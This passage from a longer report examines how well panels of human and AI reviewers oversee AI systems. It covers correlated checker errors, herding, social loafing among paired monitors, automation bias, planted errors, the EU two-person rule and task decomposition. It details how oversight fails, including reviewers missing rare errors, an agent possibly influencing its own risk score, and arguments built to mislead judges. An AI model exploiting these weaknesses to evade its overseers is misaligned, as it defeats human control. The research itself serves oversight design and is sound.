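*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20% and *r* at 0.3, 8.8% of false claims get past both checkers. Halving the correlation reduces this to 6.4%, but halving each checker's error rate reduces it to 3.7%. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they read models' judgements from internal activity instead of written answers. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared misses only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared misses rose slightly.

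Hossain and colleagues also found that variety can reduce accuracy. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models on their own. On a second set of comparisons, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

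Asking a panel about opposite claims can reveal some shared mistakes, even without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two checkers both say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. The method can't catch checkers who consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Another safeguard is for people to decide before they see the AI's judgement. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), using ten existing sets of judgements on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. This was more accurate in all ten sets than letting one person decide with the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

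But the gain came from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker procedure was about 12 points less accurate than a person with advice. In those cases, the second person overruled the AI in only 47% of disagreements, while people who had received the mistaken advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. A panel meant mainly to catch an AI system's rare but dangerous errors should look at performance on those errors, not only at overall accuracy. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

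### Seeing what others answered

People can copy each other's answers as well as an assistant's. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border, and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Some students saw what others had answered. Their estimates became more alike, but the group became no more accurate, and the students grew more confident.

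Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a more hopeful result in 2017, from an online experiment with 1,360 people. When each person saw the answers of the same number of neighbours, the group's average improved over the rounds, because people with better estimates changed them less. Dalkey explained why Delphi can work in much the same way. But when one person was connected to everybody else, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was good. A director who speaks first in a review meeting, or an AI assistant that everybody consults, may have the same effect.

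*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* notes that people do better when they vote independently and then revise, but argues that seeing earlier votes does harm if they haven't first voted independently. Frey and van de Rijt's *Appendix to "Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd"* lists the results for 25 easier questions. In the first four sessions, independent voters reached a correct majority 91 times out of 100, compared with 78 times for people who voted in sequence.

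A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each person would be right 60% of the time alone, but follows the crowd once one answer is two votes ahead. If the first two people agree, everyone after them copies their answer. If they disagree, their votes cancel and the next two people are in the same position as the first two. The chance that the crowd settles on the right answer is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, however many people vote. A majority of 101 independent voters would be right 98% of the time.

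In this model, the later voters are individually more accurate, at 69% rather than 60%. In the real experiments too, social information improved individual votes but produced more wrong majorities. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute, describes a follow-up in which 100 people answered each question. The group eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but never on difficult ones.

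### Ordinary people against fact-checkers

Groups of non-experts can match professionals on some tasks. In 2021 Jennifer Allen and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers research 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. They also asked 1,128 Americans to rate the articles' accuracy after reading only the headline and first sentence. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

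Balancing the parties was a way to make political mistakes cancel out. But the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, so the benchmark was fairly low, and Allen and colleagues measured agreement with professionals rather than accuracy.

Crowds did worse on fresh news. Also in 2021, William Godel and colleagues had ordinary people and professionals judge 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. The crowds did not match the professionals, even when software combined the crowds' ratings. They did best when the researchers used only people who knew a lot about politics. An AI system's newest failures may resemble fresh news more than familiar kinds of false story, so a lay panel would need testing on recent cases before anyone relied on it.

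### The Good Judgment Project

The IARPA forecasting tournaments let researchers test ways of improving a crowd's forecasts on hundreds of questions. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

The training took less than an hour and covered habits such as starting from a base rate and averaging several estimates. Trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones in each of the four years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Working in teams made forecasts less independent, but teammates could share articles and question one another's reasoning, which evidently improved their individual forecasts enough to outweigh the loss of variety. The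 project also put its best 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, into teams, and they improved further.

The last step was to combine the forecasts. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the weighted average away from 50%. One simple formula for this turns a probability *p* into

*p*² ÷ (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

which changes 70% to about 84%. The reason for the adjustment is that forecasters often know different things. If two reviewers each put the chance of a failure at 70%, because one has seen a suspicious log and the other a suspicious test result, somebody who had seen both would be more confident than either. But if both reviewers read the same log, or asked the same assistant about it, 70% was right to begin with. A panel has to know where its members got their evidence before it can decide how far to adjust.

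The project's combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These figures reflect all the project's methods together, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

### Giving better judges more weight

If some reviewers are more accurate than others, their votes should count for more. When reviewers' errors are independent, the best weight for a reviewer who is right with probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% reviewer should outvote five 60% reviewers.

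Somebody must measure those probabilities, and confidence is a poor substitute, as Dalkey found with his students. The standard method for expert estimates, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, uses test questions from the experts' own field whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts score well if their ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time and are narrow enough to be useful. An expert who scores badly may get no weight in the combined estimate.

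Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Weighted panels did better than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. The weighted panels' ranges were less reliable but about twice as informative.

A short test can pick the wrong person. If one reviewer is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the weaker one will do at least as well on a ten-question test about 22% of the time. With 50 questions, this falls to about 2%. An organisation overseeing AI could build such a test from old incidents and planted flaws, but it would have to replace the questions as systems changed.

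Giving more accurate judges more weight does little to correct mistakes the judges share. When Kohli weighted the nine models by their accuracy on questions with known answers, the panel improved from 72.0% to 72.2%. Such questions are still useful for finding out which mistakes the judges share. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples before choosing a voting method, though on eight new datasets their selection procedure chose plain majority voting every time.

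### The World against Kasparov and Carlsen

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played an online game against "the World", a group of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. He was stronger than nearly all of them. Kasparov won after 62 moves over four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

The World relied heavily on one person, Irina Krush, a 15-year-old expert adviser. She collected the forum's analysis into a single tree of possible moves, and voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Voters also had computer help. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) blames the World's defeat on voters who ignored the best advice at a key moment. That probably refers to move 58, when Krush's recommendation arrived late and a weaker move won the vote by 49% to 44%.

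Later computer analysis of the endgame contradicts this explanation. The World was already lost by move 58, whichever of the two moves it chose. The decisive mistake came on move 54, when voters did follow Krush and the forum. Another adviser had recommended a move that would have held the draw. Chess programs of the time were nearly useless in that kind of position, so it would not have helped if thousands of people had checked the move with their computers.

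Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, faced a larger crowd in 2025 and drew after 32 moves, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. AP's *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is forced into a draw* notes that Chess.com had predicted an easy win for him. The crowd cast about 508,000 votes, or roughly 16,000 per move. It had a day for each move, a forum and five coaches. The game used a shuffled starting position, so memorised openings were of little use to either side.

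The crowd nearly lost on move five, when 35% voted for a move that would have given away a piece. It came second by only about 700 votes. Fischwitsch, one of the coaches, describes in *Magnus Vs. The World Update* how the blunder led the early voting until discussion on the forum turned people against it. The coaches later tried to agree on good moves in advance and vote for them early, so that others would follow. In effect they used the herding that Frey and van de Rijt had studied, but with carefully prepared first votes. The coaches weren't always right. On move 12 the crowd overruled them, and Carlsen later decided the crowd's move had been good.

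It is harder to know whether the World had computer help in 2025. Chess.com's *Site Playing Rules* let vote chess teams discuss their games but forbid engines unless both sides agree, and its *Fair Play Policy* bans automated analysis of games in progress. But nobody could watch 143,000 players, and a free program could easily have beaten Carlsen. A few rule-breakers could have posted an engine's moves on the forum for everyone else to vote for.

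## Do two people watch an automated system better than one?

Most outputs from a running AI system are fine, and organisations often assign two people to monitor them, hoping that one will notice what the other misses. In laboratory experiments, the second person has usually added little, because people check less when they know someone else is checking too. This changes when they expect feedback on their own performance.

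### Why a second monitor should help

The case for a second person monitoring a system comes from engineering, where a backup part takes over if the first one fails. The detection formula for reviewers who search separately also applies to people who watch separately, so if each of two people catches 80% of a system's failures, the pair catches 96%.

Two people who each catch 80% of failures will together catch 96% only if their misses are independent and each works as hard in a pair as alone. People with the same training or tools tend to make the same mistakes. If sharing the job lowers each person's rate from 80% to 55%, both will miss about 20% of failures (0.45 × 0.45), even if their misses are independent. The pair then catches about 80%, the same as one person alone, and costs twice as much.

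In general, if one person alone catches a share *p* of failures, a pair is no better once each member's share has dropped to

1 − √(1 − *p*)

| One person alone catches | A pair is no better if each catches only | Drop in each person's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

So the better people are at monitoring alone, the less they have to slacken before a partner makes no difference.

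Psychologists call this slackening *social loafing*, which means putting in less effort because others share responsibility for the task. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a 1989 experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

According to *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people loaf more when nobody evaluates them individually, when the task seems unimportant, when their partner is good at the task, and when their work duplicates the partner's. Watching a reliable AI system alongside a competent colleague can easily meet all four conditions.

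### The Berlin experiments

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) of the Technical University of Berlin tested pairs of people overseeing automation in a simulated chemical plant. The 36 participants, nearly all students, ran its control room for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed the coolant in two tanks, and watched an automated system diagnose one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings, such as temperature and pressure. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and they could no longer check it.

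Some participants worked alone. The others met a partner who did the same monitoring behind a partition, and they learned that only the pair's joint result would count. All participants believed the system was reliable but not perfect. In fact it made no mistakes, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many failures they caught.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
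| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| Two partners together | 125 |

Having a partner reduced each person's checking by about a quarter. Together, the partners covered slightly more diagnoses than one person alone, but the difference could be due to chance. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked independently and as much as people did alone. Loafing therefore eliminated about half of the possible gain.

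The experiment had only about nine pairs, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from adding a second person. The pairs were ahead for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone began to check more and people with partners slightly less, and the pairs' lead almost disappeared.

In an earlier Berlin experiment, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel told some participants that the experimenters would track each partner's monitoring and report the results to them afterwards. These participants loafed less than those who had a partner but expected no such report.

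*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested the idea again in two experiments in which the system did fail. People who had a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Partners who expected individual feedback each found about as many failures as people working alone, so their pairs did better than one person.

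The participants expected this feedback only after the experiment, so they must have monitored better because they expected it, not because they learned from it. An organisation could copy this by logging who checked what and regularly telling reviewers how they did, but somebody would then have to know the reviewers' names, even on an otherwise anonymous panel. The sessions were also short, and the effect might wear off over months if nobody acts on the results.

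### Checking after somebody else

In many organisations, one person checks the work and then passes it to a second person to check again. The second person can see how good the first is, which gives them more reason to relax. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

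In their own experiment, Cymek and colleagues replaced the first person with a robot arm. Forty-two students looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student looked and for how long. Some students worked alone. The others received pictures on which the robot had supposedly marked the defects in red. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed 5 of the last 24.

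Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet both groups searched about the same area for about the same time and felt equally responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot were "looking but not seeing". If they are right, a manager who measured only how long reviewers spent on each output would miss the problem.

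The experiment was small, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Loafing is one possible explanation. Another is that people easily overlook things they rarely see, and the students had searched for about an hour before the robot missed its first defect.

The second check was still worthwhile. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students raised the total to about 94. Students working alone found only about 80%.

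### Automation bias in crews of two

*Automation bias* means relying on an automated system instead of checking it. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

Skitka measured both in a simple flight simulator. Eighty students had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

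The aid failed to announce six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.9 of them. But because it was usually right, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 89 compared with 84.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone. All were students, and all had the automated aid. Both crew members were responsible for watching the instruments, but only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to solve. Crews missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.9 of the six events the aid failed to announce and followed 3.3 of its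 six wrong instructions.

The experiment also compared three sets of instructions:

| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check what the aid told them | 3.8 |
| They must check what the aid told them | 3.3 |
| They must check, and people tend to make these two kinds of error | 2.6 |

Only explaining the errors made a reliable difference. Ordering students to check and adding "Verify" to every message from the aid did not. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing reminds them to look for an event the aid fails to announce.

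Training people about automation bias may therefore help more when an AI agent asks them to approve a harmful action than when it takes the action without telling them.

### When extra monitors lower safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear facilities could make them less secure. Guards may leave the work to one another, and each new guard could help a thief. Managers who feel well protected may also take more risks. Similarly, a company might release a more dangerous AI system because two people are watching it.

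Backups can also share a weakness. When the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded in 1989, fragments disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey summarise a calculation by Sagan in which each added person reduces everybody's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three then do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The size at which this happens depends heavily on what "15%" means. The table starts with one person who catches 80% of failures:

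| People watching | Failures caught if each person's rate falls by 15 percentage points per added colleague | Failures caught if each person's rate falls by 15% of its current value per added colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 90% |
| 3 | 88% | 92% |
| 4 | 82% | 93% |
| 5 | 67% | 93% |

Five people do worse than one under the first assumption, but it takes 13 to do worse than one under the second. The Berlin experiments only used pairs, so they can't show which assumption is more realistic. However, having one partner reduced checking by about 25%, which is more than Sagan assumed.

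### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have used pairs of checkers for decades, and many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Hospital staff also have far more at stake than students in a simulator. In a 1992 trial on Australian geriatric wards, errors fell from about 3 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to about 2 with two. If the second nurse had independently caught 80% of the first one's errors, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6.

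Nurses who double-check doses often don't do so independently. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required a double check. Only 1% of these received an independent check. In over 90% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the dose she had worked out. Mandatory double checks had no clear effect on errors.

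Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to. Perhaps they paid more attention because they had a reason for asking for the check, but they may also have chosen different medicines to check or had more time. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

Evidence from breast cancer screening is more favourable to a second check, though not to a second person. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries find this hard to staff. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading.

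In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist.

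Gommers and colleagues found that screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one were slightly rarer in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

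So for most examinations, AI support could replace the second radiologist without loss of accuracy. But the trial doesn't show how well one person catches the AI's mistakes compared with two. Testing that would have required a group of women whose examinations were all read by two radiologists with AI support, whatever the score. The radiologists were also using the AI to help them find cancer, whereas an overseer's main job is to find the AI's failures.

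The AI may also have needed little correction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, in which one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Neither fell short of the two radiologists by more than the trial's allowed margin.

The trial does suggest a good way to divide people's attention. The second radiologist read only the examinations that the software rated riskiest, rather than everything the first had read. An organisation could similarly send an AI agent's riskiest actions to two reviewers, provided that the agent can't influence the risk score.

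### Why rarer errors make attention more expensive

Passi and Singh (2026) studied the use of AI agents in a biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

Economics points the same way. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that checking an output properly costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort, and that her employer finds out she skipped a check only if the output was wrong. She will keep checking only if the expected penalty for skipping is more than $1:

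| The AI system is wrong | The reviewer checks if being caught would cost her more than |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | $10 |
| 1 time in 100 | $100 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | $1,000 |

An employer normally can't fine a reviewer $1,000 for skipping one check, but can threaten to dismiss her. That threat works only if the job pays well enough that she would hate to lose it, which makes good monitoring more expensive. Professional pride can provide some of the incentive, but Bastani and Cachon's research suggests that it won't be enough by itself.

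According to the Wharton summary, an organisation might reasonably delay using a better AI system, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It might also choose a system with predictable weaknesses, so that people know when to look closely.

Another solution is to plant errors. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener whether they spotted the weapons it added. In the example, where the AI system is wrong 1 time in 1,000, the employer could cut the necessary penalty from $1,000 to a little over $90 by planting an error in 1 output out of 100.

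Planted errors would also give reviewers the individual feedback that worked in Berlin. But they have to look like the system's real failures, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. The organisation must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before they do harm.

### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires a two-person check for one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

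Both people must agree before anyone acts, so one doubter is enough to protect someone the software has misidentified. If each person confirms 20% of false matches, and they judge independently, both will confirm only 4%. But if each is less careful because the other is also checking, and confirms 45%, about 20% of false matches will get through, as many as with one careful person. The rule also causes more true matches to be missed. If each person confirms 90% of them, the two together will confirm only 81%.

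The word "separately" should rule out the kind of check that was common in the children's hospital, where one nurse told the other what to expect. But the article doesn't require anyone to measure how well each person checks or to give them feedback. It does require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which could help because accepting a false match is a commission error, the kind that training reduced in Skitka's experiment. The two-person rule applies only once there is a match, so it doesn't help when the software fails to recognise someone.

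The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when two separate checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed it without changing its wording. The official text published by the Council of the European Union sets the new date at 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

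## Dividing a large review among many people, and how fast it can go

Two people who watch the same system repeat much of each other's work. If each reviewer takes a different part instead, ten reviewers can cover ten times as much as one. This is easy when the work consists of separate items, such as unrelated bug reports. When the parts depend on one another, dividing the work makes some mistakes harder to see, and reviewers need time to share what they find.

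### The case for splitting up hard judgements

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explains how a group could answer a question too big for one person, using the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transport system. One assistant compares the costs, another compares how useful the designs would be, and a third looks for risks. Each can split their question again. The first, for example, might separate construction costs from maintenance costs. The person at the top reads a few short answers and decides how much money a shorter wait for the bus is worth. If every small question gets a good answer, the group can judge a design that none of its members understands as a whole.

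In iterated amplification, a person's assistants are copies of an AI model. The person breaks a question into smaller ones, the copies answer these, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies better assistants for harder questions. People can therefore train a model on tasks they couldn't judge alone, as long as they can split up the questions and put the answers together.

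Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people, because the copies have no office politics and don't have to work efficiently. Even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model can learn from the result. A company paying ten human reviewers would want a larger improvement. Christiano and his coauthors also concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

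The paper's experiments involved no people. A hand-written program split up five small computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned to solve them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can split up real tasks.

### Ten minutes each

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tried dividing work among people in 2018. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes how 103 programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles that require writing a program. Each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then left their code and notes for someone who had never seen the puzzle. One of the easier puzzles asked how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

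The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. The time spent varied widely between puzzles, since 15 of them had no more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, and they think players might have improved with practice.

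The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total. They made good progress, but a mistake in one line of the code remained when the last player finished. Each player's ten minutes was too little time to understand the puzzle and the program well enough to find it.

One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten-minute turn reading. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job that required no knowledge of the full puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. In some relays, players spent their turns tidying the notes for later players.

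### Fixed workflows for crowds

Researchers who hire people online for small tasks have more experience dividing work. In 2010 Michael Bernstein and colleagues built Soylent, a word processor add-on that sent paragraphs to paid workers. One group marked passages that needed attention, a second then suggested corrections, and a third voted on the suggestions. In five texts with 49 errors, the workers caught 33, Microsoft Word's grammar checker caught 15, and the two together caught 40.

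Proofreading is easy to divide because most errors sit inside a single sentence. Writing an encyclopedia article is harder to divide, but in 2011 Aniket Kittur and colleagues had one worker write an outline, others collect facts for each heading, and others turn the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated these articles higher than ones that workers had written alone.

Building software was less successful. For *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 workers in six online teams that each had to build a web application in a fixed sequence of steps. The sequence helped people see what to do next but often stopped them from changing the plan when a later step revealed a problem with an earlier one. These were case studies with no comparison group, so they show how fixed workflows can fail but not how often.

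A review of an AI system could run into the same problem. If the person reading the logs finds that the system behaves differently at night, the people testing it may need to start again with different tests. They can't do that if the workflow has already closed the testing step.

### Mistakes that lie between the parts

Critics of task decomposition object that some errors aren't in any single part. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software reported thruster force in American units and another team's software treated the figures as metric. Each program's arithmetic was correct, so a reviewer who read only one of them, without knowing which units the other used, could have approved it.

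However, the written specification for the data passed between the two programs required metric units. A reviewer with that document could have found the error by checking a single program. So if a group writes down what each part must deliver to the others, reviewers can find some errors between parts by checking one part alone. This works only for the connections that somebody thought to write down.

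Ought (2020) tested the objection more directly. Experts read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step, such as one smaller claim with its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

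The group classified 69% of the 49 claims correctly under the scoring rule that worked best, and only one of the 11 claims it accepted was false. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance, so separate checking helped. But Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the results. The group did barely better than guessing under another reasonable rule, accepting nine false claims and rejecting 12 true ones.

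In eight of those nine cases, the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. In one case, the main claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that he emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited to see the film spread. But he was excited because of its artistic treatment of history, so the main claim did not follow from the smaller ones. The expert who wanted to point this out could only quote from the review, and a quotation cannot show that something is absent.

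Other errors came from missing context. One review called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", and the judges had to decide whether the characters were high-school students. Details scattered through the review showed that they were immature adults, but no single short quotation was enough to show this.

These results support the objection, although they don't show that splitting up a judgement always fails. Requiring every step to pass also caused a separate problem, because it can reject sound arguments. If judges correctly approve each sound step 90% of the time, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66% of the time, and one with 20 passes only 12%. A more lenient rule would let more bad arguments through. Reviewing is harder still when somebody wants to mislead the reviewers. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a long argument can contain a fatal flaw even though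 nearly every step a judge might check is sound, and that true statements can be misleading in combination.

A panel that divides a review should therefore assign someone to check the connections between the parts. That person would ask what each conclusion assumes about the others and what evidence nobody has looked for, without needing to reread every part. Ought's suggestions included letting critics explain a flaw in their own words.

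### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions can't be split into steps, but specialists can still narrow down the answer. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

Each case has *K* possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each answer. The organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is the one in her field. If she says yes, they know the right answer and the case is fully labelled. If she says no, they know only that one option is wrong.

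The rejections are still informative, because a system that answers correctly never picks the option a specialist has correctly ruled out. A system that answers wrongly has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. The specialist's option is equally likely to be any of these, so the system picks it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If the system's accuracy is *A*, the share of cases in which it avoids the ruled-out option is

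*q* = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1)

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If there are four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one 93.3% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or about 80%. The 93.3% figure makes the system look more accurate than it is, since even random guessing, which is right 25% of the time, would avoid the ruled-out option 75% of the time.

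A rejection carries less information than a full label. To estimate accuracy as precisely as one full label does, the organisers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* rejections:

| Options | System is right 80% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 17 | 41 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 29 | 71 |

The method is therefore weakest when the system performs poorly and has many options to choose from. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem with a model that sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right only about a fifth of the time. Even with 15 rejections for every full label, the estimate from rejections had a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 7 for the estimate from full labels. On a set of medical abstracts, the two methods gave much closer estimates, 69% and 70%.

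Yin and colleagues generated the answers in these tests from existing answer keys rather than collecting them from specialists. The tests therefore show that the mathematics works if specialists behave as assumed.

The random method saves the specialists little time compared with asking them one after another about each case until only one answer remains. With four options and a system that is right 80% of the time, 100 requests under the random method produce about 25 full labels and 75 rejections, which together are worth about 46 full labels. Asking the specialists in turn takes 2.25 requests per case on average, so 100 requests would produce about 44 full labels. The random method's main advantage is that nobody has to bring several specialists to the same case.

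The method also assumes that exactly one option is right and that some specialist is responsible for it. Yin and colleagues suggest using it to find software faults, with engineers confirming that a bug isn't in their component. But if the bug arises only where two components meet, as with the Mars orbiter, every engineer could confidently rule out their own component.

Specialists' mistakes can make the system look less accurate than it is. Suppose 5% of all their rejections rule out the right answer, and these mistakes are unrelated to the system's own. With four options, a system that is right 80% of the time will then appear to be right 69% of the time. But most rejections are easy to get right because the case belongs to another specialist's field. If specialists wrongly reject 5% of the cases in their own fields, only 1.6% of all rejections are mistaken, and the system appears to be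 right about 76% of the time.

Mistakes that specialists share with the system have the opposite effect. If the specialists rule out the right answer only in cases where the system also missed it, the system seems to have avoided a wrong option. If 5% of rejections are mistaken in this way, the system's estimated accuracy rises to 81%. A few cases with known answers would help the organisers learn which kind of mistake their specialists make. Statisticians have also developed versions of the method that allow for errors.

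### Why more reviewers may not be faster

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Five people form 10 pairs, and 50 people form 1,225. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late project can make it later.

In an invented example, reviewers divide 400 hours of reading equally, and every pair needs one hour to compare notes.

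| Reviewers | Pairs | Reading per person | Talking per person | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| 10 | 45 | 40 | 9 | 49 |
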